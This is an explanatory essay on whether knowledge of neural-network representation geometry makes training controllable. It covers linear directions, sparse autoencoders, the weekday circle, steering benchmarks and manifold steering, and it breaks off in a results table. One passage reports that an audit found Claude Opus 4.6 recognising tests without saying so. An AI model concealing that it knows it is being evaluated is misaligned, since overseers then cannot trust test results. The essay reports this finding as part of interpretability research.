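# Does understanding the geometry of a neural network's representations make its training more controllable?

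## Directions, manifolds and what would count as control

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures how wrong its output is and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The weights aren't labelled, so developers mostly learn what training has taught a model by testing it. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, offers another way to find out. Researchers in this field have found that many concepts correspond to recognisable shapes in the numbers a network computes as it runs. The formality of a sentence may correspond to a straight line, for example, and the days of the week to a circle. Some of these researchers now argue that a developer who knows these shapes can decide what training will produce. How far that is true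 depends a good deal on what counts as control.

### Activations and directions

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer computes an update from a token's vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds it to the token's vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its value at one layer, for one token, is an activation, and the way a network encodes information in its activations is a representation. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into probabilities for the next token.

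The 4,096 numbers are also the coordinates of a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Distances, angles and averages work the same way in this space as they do in two dimensions, and "geometry" here refers only to them.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has its own direction in this space, and the distance an activation lies along that direction gives the intensity of the concept. As a formula:

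a ≈ b + x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + …

Here a is the activation, b is a baseline common to all activations, each v is the direction of one concept, and each x is the amount of that concept in the current text. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a May 2026 essay from a company that sells interpretability tools, uses "linear" in this sense but notes that the word has other definitions, some of which allow curves. If the hypothesis held everywhere, control would only require adding vectors, such as the formality vector to make text more formal.

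The simplest way to find such a vector is a difference of means. Average the activations on texts that have the concept, average those on texts that lack it, and subtract. Take an imaginary network with two numbers per activation, and six sentences:

| Sentence | Activation | Score along (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A, formal | (2, 1) | 6 |
| B, formal | (2, 3) | 10 |
| C, formal | (2, 5) | 14 |
| D, informal | (0, −2) | −4 |
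| E, informal | (0, 1) | 2 |
| F, informal | (0, 4) | 8 |

The formal average is (2, 3) and the informal average is (0, 1), so the direction from informal to formal is their difference, (2, 2). Adding it to sentence E's activation gives (2, 3), which equals the formal average. We can measure an activation's formality by multiplying it with the direction entry by entry and adding the products. For sentence A, this gives 2 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 6.

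The scores show a flaw, because informal sentence F outranks formal sentence A. In this invented sample, the first number tracks formality perfectly, but the second tracks something else, say length, and the formal sentences happened to be longer on average. The difference of means includes both, so a developer who adds it for formality also gets longer sentences. Matching the examples helps reduce this overlap. For a truthfulness vector, Goodfire describes averaging several true statements and subtracting similar but false ones, so that little besides truth differs between the groups.

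A linear probe uses the same labelled examples, but it is trained to find the weighted sum that best separates the groups. Here it would settle on weights of 1 and 0 with a cut-off at 1, and sort all six sentences correctly. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network's later layers use it.

Both methods need someone to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set:

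a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The directions d are called features. The amounts f are never negative, and nearly all are zero for any one activation. In a common version, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the f's. A person or another language model then reads the texts on which a feature is strongest and labels it. On the six sentences, an ideal SAE would return (1, 0) and (0, 1) as separate features, and the labeller would have to work out that one means formality and the other length.

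Researchers began using SAEs because a network's individual neurons seemed unreadable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. An SAE is a way to separate them.

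### The circle of weekdays

Some concepts do not fit on a line. Placing the days of the week on a line would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends, even though Monday follows Sunday. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to search two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, for representations that do not break down into separate one-dimensional parts. The representations they found include circles for the days of the week and the months of the year.

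The circle is easy to reproduce. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) averaged the activations of Llama-3.1-8B over many short prompts for each day of the week. This gave seven points in the full activation space, and they fitted a smooth closed curve through them. They checked that the shortest round trip through the points visits the days in calendar order. In the plane that shows the circle best, neighbouring days are between 44 and 60 degrees apart, compared with about 51 degrees for even spacing. A curve or surface like this, on which the activations for related values lie, is called an activation manifold.

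Simple vector arithmetic fails when representations lie on a curve. Suppose the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). Going from Monday to Tuesday then means adding (−0.38, 0.78), but going from Thursday to Friday means adding (0, −0.87), which points in nearly the opposite direction, so no single vector represents "one day later". Averaging fails too, because the average of Monday and Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), which is close to the centre of the circle, where there are no days.

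Goodfire gives the usual explanation of why a model that only learns to predict text arranges the months in a circle. January is close to February and December and far from June, so neighbouring months appear in similar contexts, and a model that must capture these similarities with limited room will give them similar vectors. A small example with seasons shows why this produces a circle. Suppose that counting contexts gives each season a similarity of 2 with itself, 1 with each neighbour and 0 with the season opposite. The vectors spring (1, 1, 0), summer (1, 0, 1), autumn (1, −1, 0) and winter (1, 0, −1) have products, computed as in the table above, that match these numbers exactly, and any other solution is the same figure rotated or mirrored. The first number is the same for all four seasons, and removing it leaves four evenly spaced points on a circle. A language model does not literally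 solve this problem, but the example shows that a cycle in the statistics of text is enough to produce a circle, even if the model computes nothing cyclic.

The evidence is mixed on whether the parts of the circle between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues concluded that the circle respects a continuous notion of time, because phrases for early hours shift a day's activation towards the day before and phrases for late hours shift it towards the day after. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts with explicit clock times, but the largest was 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved the activations about as much. Of the variation between hours, 99.8 per cent lay outside the plane of the circle. On prompts like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", growing uncertainty between the two days moved the activation inwards along one day's radius, by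 21 to 27 per cent at an even split. Its angle stayed roughly the same, so uncertainty did not place it between the days either.

They also took 49,678 excerpts of web text that end in a weekday. At first the activations for each day looked very spread out. For most of these excerpts, the researchers swapped in the other six days, keeping the preceding words fixed, and subtracted the average of the seven versions. This removed the effect of context that all the days shared, and seven separate clusters appeared. Their interventions on the circle also suggest separate states. The safest reading is that Llama-3.1-8B has seven weekday states arranged in a circle, and that the line joining them comes from the researchers' curve-fitting. Weekdays are a hard case for continuity because there are only seven of them. Colour might give a different result, but Gupta and colleagues leave it for later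 work.

### How one curve becomes twenty-three features

SAEs represent curves poorly because training penalizes the sum of the f's. Take a point on a circle of radius 1, halfway between the two axes, at (0.71, 0.71). An SAE with one feature along each axis can reconstruct the point with a total of 0.71 + 0.71 ≈ 1.41, but an SAE with a feature pointing at it needs a total of only 1. The penalty therefore favors a separate feature for each stretch of the curve, and an SAE with enough spare features will place them along its whole length. Each feature's label then comes from the texts on its own stretch.

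Goodfire's researchers found a curve in a language model along which words are ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore". "Door" is near one end, "car" is further along, and "wire" is at the far end. Twenty-three SAE features together reconstruct the curve. Their labels include words beginning with "Hor", statistical correlation, human evolutionary history, names for the parties in legal opinions, and the boundaries between XML tags, but none mentions rhyme. Goodfire says that SAEs "shatter" manifolds. A developer who wanted to weaken the model's representation of rhyme could not tell from the labels which features to change.

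The pieces can be put back together. Engels and colleagues used SAEs to help find the weekday circle, and Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) lists a later study by Bhalla and colleagues that assembles manifolds from SAE features without supervision.

### Existence, use and control

Researchers can make three separate claims about a structure: that it exists in a network, that the network uses it, and that a developer can use it to decide what training produces. The seasons show that a circle can exist for reasons unrelated to use. To show that a network uses a circle, researchers need evidence about what the network computes. Engels and colleagues report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B rely on their circles for sums that wrap around, such as finding the day two days after Saturday. Work by Feucht and colleagues in 2026 complicates this finding. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found an all-purpose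 addition module that, in Goodfire's summary, operates on circular representations of numbers. Gupta and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that a model can hold a circle for a cyclic concept and do the calculation without it.

Establishing control over training requires still more evidence. An experiment that changes activations in a trained model can show that a structure drives behaviour while the weights are fixed, but training changes the weights and may change the structure too.

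Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026) makes the most confident case that this last step is possible. It compares ordinary training to an open-loop control system, like a heater on a timer with no thermostat. Developers train, evaluate, adjust the data and train again. Goodfire wants to close the loop by looking at what a model is about to learn from each example and choosing which parts to keep. For example, training on many texts that do arithmetic in pirate speech improves a model's arithmetic but also makes it talk like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire takes the gradient, which determines how training changes the network, and measures how far it points along each SAE feature, weighted by how active the feature is. Mathematics and pirate speech show up as different entries, as do unintended lessons such as using encouraging language and opening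 sentences with "So".

The May essay adds an argument based on curvature. Goodfire trained a small network to predict the next image in a simulation of a car in a valley. The network's vectors for the car's positions lie along a curve. When the researchers moved a vector along the curve, the car in the predicted image slid smoothly over the hill. When they moved it in a straight line between two positions, the image became garbled on the way, or the car jumped to a third position where the line crossed the curve again. Goodfire concludes that control needs tools that account for the shape of representations. The demonstration is clean, but it uses a toy setup with one known variable, and it changes the output of a finished network, so it provides no direct evidence about training.

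Goodfire is also more open about the obstacles than its headline claims suggest. In the February essay, it concedes that networks have a lot of manifold structure which "we don't yet know how to characterize or exploit without substantial effort", and that the meanings of a model's parts drift during training. It also warns that simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails because the model learns the same thing another way, though it says other algorithms succeed. The company has a commercial stake in the argument. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* mentions talks between OpenAI and Goodfire over a possible acquisition or partnership.

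Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has moved the other way. Its interpretability team had long aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, reports that over the past year the team has shifted towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It did so because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output catches less, and because real incidents of misbehaviour need investigating. One tool from this newer work describes activations in words, without trying to describe a shape. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to write the description and another to rebuild the activation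 from it. Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model had recognised a test without mentioning it.

The two positions overlap. Goodfire wrote in its February essay that useful progress does not require complete mechanistic understanding, and Lindsey gives anticipating how training will shape a model's alignment as one reason for the change. They disagree about whether mapping the geometry in detail is the best way to achieve that goal.

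Even at Goodfire, it is an open question which units best describe a network's representations. Cammarata, who works there, now thinks that superposition was a misreading and that most single neurons in modern networks have one main function, though the essay presents this as a working hypothesis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published by Goodfire six months after the company argued that control requires manifolds, gives evidence that individual neurons are workable units too. In the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the expert layers raised prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Using short written descriptions of neurons, a judge model could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a given passage, measured against random text.

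### Four tests of control

Arguments of this kind will not settle whether geometry helps a developer. Results might, if they answer four questions.

An effect is better evidence of control if someone predicted it from the geometry before the training run or the intervention, because that prediction could have failed. A finished model always has some geometry, and a researcher who already knows how the model behaves can usually find a direction that goes with the behaviour. In the pirate example, the developer would have to predict the unwanted openings with "So" from the gradient first, and then find them in the trained model.

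An intervention can also change properties it wasn't meant to change. The formality vector in the table also included a difference in sentence length, and a real vector of 4,096 numbers can include many more unintended differences. These off-target effects may be trivial or may reduce the model's general ability, and readers can't tell which if a paper measures only the intended change.

A method that uses geometry should beat one that ignores it, since a developer can often get the same result with a better prompt, cleaner data or ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller set of examples. Goodfire acknowledges this about its pirate example. One could write arithmetic solutions in plain English and train on those, or pair plain and pirate-style answers and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on chosen and rejected responses. The interpretability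 team at Google DeepMind, which turned away from full reverse-engineering a year before Anthropic's announcement, makes such comparisons a rule. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) advise trying the simplest method first and adding complexity only if it fails.

One test of control is whether the result holds outside the setting where it was found. A direction computed from twenty prompts may work on those twenty and fail on the next hundred. It may also work only in one model, or only at one stage of that model's training. The last possibility matters most for steering training, because training changes the weights that gave the direction its meaning.

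## Steering a trained model along a fixed direction

The most direct way to use a concept direction is linear steering, which adds the direction to a trained model's activations while the model generates text. The weights don't change, and the effect ends when the developer stops adding the vector. Steering is also an easy first check, because a direction that doesn't change a trained model's behavior gives little reason to expect control over a model whose weights are still changing.

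### From prompt pairs to a steered reply

Suppose a developer wants more formal replies. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted a formality direction from 50 pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt asks for a professional message about technology trends and the second asks for a casual one. For each pair, they ran both prompts through the model, recorded the last token's activation at a middle layer, and subtracted the casual prompt's activation from the professional prompt's. The average of the 50 differences is the difference of means, v.

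As the model writes its reply, the developer replaces each activation h at that layer with

h′ = h + αv

and lets the remaining layers continue from h′. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes towards informality. In the six-sentence example above, a strength of 1 took the informal sentence E to the formal average. A strength of 0.5 would take it only halfway, to (1, 2), and a strength of 3 would take it to (6, 7), far from any sentence in the sample. Training never prepared the later layers for activations like that, and the text tends to fall apart.

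Researchers find the steering layer and strength by trial. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tried every layer and chose layer 13 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and layer 21 for Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in the benchmark *AxBench*, tried 14 strengths for each concept. They chose the best strength on half of their test instructions and reported results on the other half, because using the same instructions for both would overstate the method's performance.

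Measuring only the trait would flatter it too. In AxBench, a second language model reads each reply and gives it 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (C), how well it relates to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any of the three is zero, the overall score is zero. A reply that is thoroughly formal and fluent but ignores the question gets 2, 0 and 2, so it scores zero rather than the 1.33 an ordinary average would give.

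### Prompting won the first large comparison

Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from a published list of SAE feature labels for Gemma-2, a family of open models from Google, and tested each method on the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter versions. For each concept, they had a language model write 72 replies that express it and paired these with 72 ordinary replies. They tested detection and steering separately. Detection means telling texts that contain the concept from texts that don't; guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Steering means producing the concept on request, scored from 0 to 2 as above.

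| Method | What it does | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | puts a written request for the concept before the instruction | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | learns an edit to activations within a small subspace | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | fine-tunes small matrices added to the weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | learns one direction, trained to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | adds the difference between two averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
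| SAE | adds the feature whose label matches the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | adds the probe's weights as a direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference of means was the best detector, but its steering score was only about a quarter of prompting's. The linear probe detects concepts almost perfectly and did even worse at steering. So how accurately a direction detects a concept, which a researcher can measure in advance, was a poor guide to how well the direction would produce that concept. Wu and colleagues found the same with SAEs. When they used the labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept, the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

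Increasing the steering strength did not fix the weaker methods, since it steadily lowered the instruction score for every method with an adjustable strength. Using a larger model did not help them much either. Prompting improved from about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma to 1.07 on the larger one, while the difference of means, at its better layer, went from 0.30 to 0.32.

The choice of concepts may have disadvantaged SAEs. Wu and colleagues concede that the automatic labels lean towards individual words and miss more abstract ideas, and *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that the list of concepts is fine-grained and not organised by subject or level of generality. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested how much the labels matter. They relabelled features of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their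 own questions with topics such as baseball, and kept up to 50 of the best feature-tag matches per forum. On several forums, steering with these features reached the score AxBench reports for LoRA. Randomly chosen features with their original labels still scored about as badly as before, so the gain came from choosing and labelling features better.

This result strengthens the case for steering with some features. It is less relevant to a developer who needs one particular concept, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept the matches that looked most promising, whereas AxBench drew its concepts at random. Prompting also improved on the simpler topics and still outperformed feature steering. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model, more useful for checking a feature's label than for running a product.

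### Narrowing the gap

Training the direction improves steering. ReFT-r1 learns its direction but, like the difference of means, adds one fixed vector at steering time. On the smaller Gemma model it scored nearly as well as prompting (0.633 against 0.698 at the earlier layer), but on the larger model it scored far lower than prompting (0.630 against 1.075).

The next gains came from varying the steering strength across tokens. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that a prompt changes a model's activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas ordinary steering applies the same strength to every token. Their method estimates a strength for each token from its activation, and learns to do this by imitating the changes that a successful prompt causes. It outperformed existing steering methods on three benchmarks and compared favourably with prompting on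 AxBench.

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, dropped the direction altogether. They trained small additions to the matrices that control attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens, using pairs of preferred and dispreferred replies for many concepts. One set of additions then serves concepts that were absent from training, and its effect on the activations depends on the context. On AxBench it beat prompting on all six models they tried:

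| Model | Prompting | MetaSteer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 1.62 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.32 | 1.55 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.05 | 1.51 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.24 | 1.52 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.35 | 1.57 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.53 | 1.59 | 0.06 |

MetaSteer's margin over prompting shrinks as the model grows in all three families, mostly because larger models follow prompts better. On five of the six models, its replies followed the instruction less closely than prompted replies did. MetaSteer is a form of fine-tuning that makes no assumption about the shape of concepts, so its success is little evidence that understanding geometry helps.

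AxBench measures only two side effects, poor fluency and ignoring the instruction. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, added tests of general knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, truthfulness and social bias, among others. They compared 19 activation methods with two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning on the same two Gemma models. For methods with an adjustable strength, side effects generally grew as the concept became more prominent. On both models, any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than the better prompting method also did more damage overall. On the larger Gemma, a version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method that acts at every layer raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of a possible 2, with an average loss of 0.12 on the normalised side-effect measures.

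Yang and colleagues did not test MetaSteer, so its wider side effects on their measures are unknown. Their results leave steering with one practical use. A developer who accepts the damage can increase α until the concept is as strong as they want, whereas a prompt has no equivalent setting. The comparison uses an older model, Gemma-2, which came out in 2024. If the trend in the table continues, prompting will be harder to beat on newer and larger models.

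### The same vector on other inputs and other models

A vector can score well on average even if it has the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs. Tan and colleagues checked for this on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's stated personality or preferences. Each question offers two answers, one of which shows the trait being tested. They computed a difference of means from the activations at the two answer tokens, then added it at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength, they subtracted the model's raw score for the other answer from its raw score for the trait answer. They then fitted a line to the seven differences and called its slope steerability. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the trait.

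On several of the 40 sets, nearly half the questions had a negative slope. A vector can still have a positive average effect on such a set if its effect on the other questions is large enough. Part of the variation came from the answer format. A model might be easier to steer when the trait answer was "Yes" than when it was "No", and the easier format differed from one set to the next. This effect remained even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the formats when they computed the vectors. On many sets, most of the variation had no known cause.

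Traits that steered well in Llama tended to steer well in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean an identical order), so a developer could use results from one model to guess which traits are worth trying in another. The order also held up fairly well when an added instruction encouraged or discouraged the trait, with correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But vectors transferred less well between prompts when the unsteered model behaved differently under them, which is a problem for developers who want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do. These results all concern a choice between two answers and may not hold for free writing. There, Yang and colleagues found that the concept often still appeared when the prompts switched from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, while fluency and relevance to the instruction declined more.

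Two models are too few to show how well a technique transfers to others. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) used up to 36 models from 14 families, though they studied techniques related to the concept vector rather than the concept vector itself. One of these, the function vector, is meant to represent a whole task, such as naming a country's capital. To make it, researchers show the model prompts with ten worked examples, average the output of each selected attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention) across the prompts, and add the averages together. Adding this vector to the model's activations as it processes a prompt with no examples should make it perform the task.

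With the original work's settings, function vectors recovered at least 90 per cent of the accuracy achieved with five worked examples in only 20 per cent of the combinations of model and task. Searching over strengths and numbers of heads raised this to 52 per cent, but about a quarter of the combinations still recovered less than half of the accuracy. These figures use the best layer for each combination. Task vectors, which replace an activation with one from a prompt with examples, reached the 90 per cent mark in 35 per cent of cases. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' depth, vocabulary, attention design and other features, and found no pattern that explained which models responded to steering. These results are less encouraging than the agreement between Llama and Qwen, but they concern different vectors and tasks, and nobody has run Tan and colleagues' test on 36 models.

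### Which part of the intervention did the work?

Some researchers replace the added vector with a matrix, which can treat each direction in activation space differently. A conceptor is one such matrix. It is fitted to the way activations vary when a trait is present, and it keeps the directions in which they vary most. Its complement shrinks those directions, so it looks like a natural tool for suppressing the trait. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, studied this version:

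h′ = m + β(I − C)(h − m)

Here m is the average activation when the trait is present, C is the conceptor, I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and β is an overall gain. Along a direction in which the activations have variance λ, the whole operation multiplies the distance from m by

β / (1 + s²λ)

where s is a setting known as the aperture. With an aperture of 0.05 and a gain of 2, a setting that goes back to earlier work on another model, the variance has to exceed 400 before the operation shrinks anything. In none of the 21 combinations of three models and seven traits did it get that high. The smallest multiplier was 1.66, so the supposed filter enlarged every deviation.

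Razdan and Balamurugan then removed C and kept everything else. Across 480 pairs of replies, covering four of the traits, the average difference in trait score ranged from −4.75 to 5.25 points out of 100, depending on the model and trait, and every confidence interval included zero. If they had only compared the steered model with the unsteered one, they would have attributed any effect of the average and the gain to the matrix. Reading the replies would not have exposed the error, because 285 of the 480 pairs differed in wording. At larger apertures the matrix does shrink some directions, but they generated no text at those apertures, so their result doesn't rule out conceptors in general.

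Shrinking also did not delete the information about the trait. A newly trained linear probe identified the trait with 89.3 per cent accuracy both before and after the filter. LEACE, a method designed to remove information that linear probes can use, lowered that to 66.3 per cent.

### Many vectors, one behaviour

Even with a single added vector, success does not identify "the" formality direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath set out to prove this in February 2026. For a small step, the effect of steering on the model's output is roughly

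o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

where o is the list of scores for every possible next token, and J, the Jacobian, records how fast each score changes as each number in the activation changes. Suppose J turns some vector n into zero. Then J(v + n) = Jv, and adding v + n has the same effect as adding v. Any multiple of n works equally well, so infinitely many vectors produce the same behaviour. Take activations with three numbers and an output that depends only on the first two. The vectors (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 5) then steer identically, though they point in very different directions.

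The proof assumes that the network is smooth enough for this approximation, that the prompts are varied enough to bring out the trait, and that steering affects the output at all. It also assumes that the researcher works with the activations of one layer. These assumptions don't guarantee that n exists. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so J has far more rows than columns and might not map any nonzero vector to zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath respond by counting the directions that have an appreciable effect, and report 57 out of 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B and 139 out of 2,048 for Qwen2.5-3B. But the remaining directions still have weak effects, while the theorem needs directions with none, and a long enough step along one of them might noticeably change the output. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so n must have no effect on any of them. It is still plausible that, in practice,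 very different vectors can be hard to tell apart by taking small steps along them.

Their experiment adds little support. They compared v with a vector of about the same length that mixes v with a random perpendicular direction, and scored formality, politeness and humour by counting marker words and similar features. The average scores differed by about a tenth of a standard deviation or less, as predicted. But the random direction alone produced scores between 96 and 102 per cent of those for v, whereas according to the theory an invisible direction should have no effect by itself. The more likely explanation for the similar scores is that the scoring barely detected the effect of either vector.

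Four kinds of extra information would make the vector unique, apart from its length:

- If several traits vary independently of one another and do not follow a bell curve, a standard statistical method called independent component analysis can separate their directions.
- If the true vector has only a few non-zero entries, enough varied measurements of its effects can single it out.
- If the trait appears in several settings with different accidental correlations, the researcher can keep the part that stays the same.
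- If there is a known relation between the vectors at successive layers, each layer constrains the others.

The third is the easiest to act on. Formality vectors from emails, speeches and contracts would have formality in common but differ in sentence length. The six-sentence example used a single sample, which mixed the two together.

The ambiguity matters because people also use concept directions to score activations and to remove concepts from them. The activation (0, 0, 1) scores 0 along (1, 2, 0) and 5 along (1, 2, 5). The two vectors steer identically but give different scores for how formal the activation is, so removing one from a model's activations would take away something different from removing the other. This may also partly explain why linear probes detect concepts so well but steer so badly in AxBench. A probe can rely on anything that accompanies the concept, including directions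 that hardly affect the output.

A successful steering experiment therefore shows that the later layers respond to v at that layer and strength, on prompts like those in the test. It doesn't show that the model itself uses v when it writes formally. Heyman and Vandeputte's comparison is evidence against assuming so, since a prompt for a trait changes activations unevenly from token to token and a fixed vector does not. Fine-tuning also changes J, so a component of v that has no effect now may acquire one after more training. Two vectors that no test of the present model could distinguish may then affect the model differently.

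## Steering along curved manifolds

A fixed vector pushes every activation in the same direction, so it can't follow a concept whose values lie on a curve. In manifold steering, the developer fits a curve to the model's activations and moves them along it. According to Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, straight-line steering works when the concept lies on a straight line, and following the curve gives developers control both while a model runs and while it trains. The experiments behind this claim all use models that have finished training.

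### The chord and the arc

The days of the week are again spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). To shift a model's answer gradually from Monday to Thursday, linear steering follows the chord, the straight line between them. The chord's midpoint is the average of the two days from the first section, 0.22 from the centre. The nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, are 0.81 away and the farthest, Saturday, is 1.22 away, so this position does little to favour any one day in the later layers. The arc of the circle from Monday to Thursday passes through Tuesday after a third of its length and Wednesday after two thirds. Its midpoint is (0.22, 0.97), which is 0.45 from each of them.

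As formulas, with t running from 0 at the start to 1 at the end:

linear steering: π(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

manifold steering: π(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

Here h₀ and h₁ are the starting and final activations, u₀ and u₁ are their positions along the curve, and s turns a position on the curve into an activation. On the circle, u is an angle and s(u) = (cos u, sin u). Monday is at 0 degrees and Thursday is at 154.3, so the halfway point is at 77.1. At that point, linear steering averages the two activations, while manifold steering averages the two angles and applies s to the result.

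*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which applies the idea to models that turn text into images, expresses the same step as an addition. In the notation above,

x′ = x + s(u + α) − s(u)

where u is the current position of activation x along the curve and α is how far to move. If the curve is a straight line, s(u) = c + uw, the added part is αw wherever x starts. That is ordinary linear steering, so linear steering is the special case of a curve that doesn't bend.

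### Fitting the curve in Llama

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked the model 49 questions of the form "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded the last token's activation at layer 28 of 32. They reduced each activation from 4,096 numbers to 64 using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most.

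Next, they averaged the activations by answer, so "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both counted towards Wednesday. They then drew a closed cubic spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, through the seven averages. A spline doesn't have to be a perfect circle, which is useful because the real loop is uneven. *CLT features sharpen the cyclical day of week manifold* describes weekend averages that sit apart from the mid-week ones.

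They built a second curve from the model's outputs. For each answer, they averaged the probabilities the model gave to the seven days, with all other tokens grouped into an eighth class. They took the square root of each probability so that ordinary distance between two points becomes the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Then they fitted a spline again. The output curve is also a loop, because a model that answers "Monday" gives most of the remaining probability to Sunday and Tuesday.

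To steer from one day to another, the researchers took 50 points along the path between the two averages. They replaced a test question's activation with each point in turn, ran the last layers, and recorded the probabilities. They repeated this for 16 questions and averaged the results. Unlike the vectors in the previous section, which developers add to an activation, these interventions overwrite it.

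### Three ways to measure a path

Wurgaft and colleagues treat both kinds of steering as attempts to find the shortest path between two activations. The paths differ because the methods measure length differently. A rule for measuring length is called a metric. It assigns a matrix G(h) to each point h, and a small step d from that point has length

√(dᵀ G(h) d)

Adding up the steps gives the length of a path, and the shortest path is a geodesic. They define three metrics.

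The flat metric is G = I, the identity matrix. It gives ordinary distance, so its geodesics are straight lines, and steering along them is linear steering.

The density metric makes travel expensive where the model's activations are rare:

G(h) = I / (αe^(−E(h)) + β)

The term e^(−E(h)) is large where activations are common and small where they are rare, and α and β are constants. Suppose that α = 1, β = 0.01, and the term is 1 on the weekday circle and 0 everywhere else. The weighted length of a step is then about its ordinary length on the circle and ten times its ordinary length off it. The arc from Monday to Thursday has an ordinary length of 2.69 and a weighted length of about 2.7. The chord has an ordinary length of only 1.95 but a weighted length of 19.5, so the shortest path now follows the circle.

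The pullback metric measures a step by how much it changes the model's output:

G(h) = J(h)ᵀ g J(h) + εI

J again measures how fast the outputs change as the activation changes, g measures distance between outputs, and ε is a small number that gives every step a nonzero length. Under this metric, a step along the previous section's invisible direction n has almost no length, so two activations that differ only along n count as nearly the same point.

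Wurgaft and colleagues mainly claim that the density and pullback metrics lead to roughly the same paths, even though the first comes from activations and the second from outputs. They tested this indirectly, using the fitted splines and an optimiser rather than computing geodesics under either metric.

### Results on days, months, letters and ages

They ran four tasks, all of them simple addition: days, months, letters of the alphabet, and people's ages from 10 to 100.

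| Task | Distance correlation: along curve | Distance correlation: straight | Energy: manifold steering | Energy: linear steering | Reverse test: optimised path | Reverse test: straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
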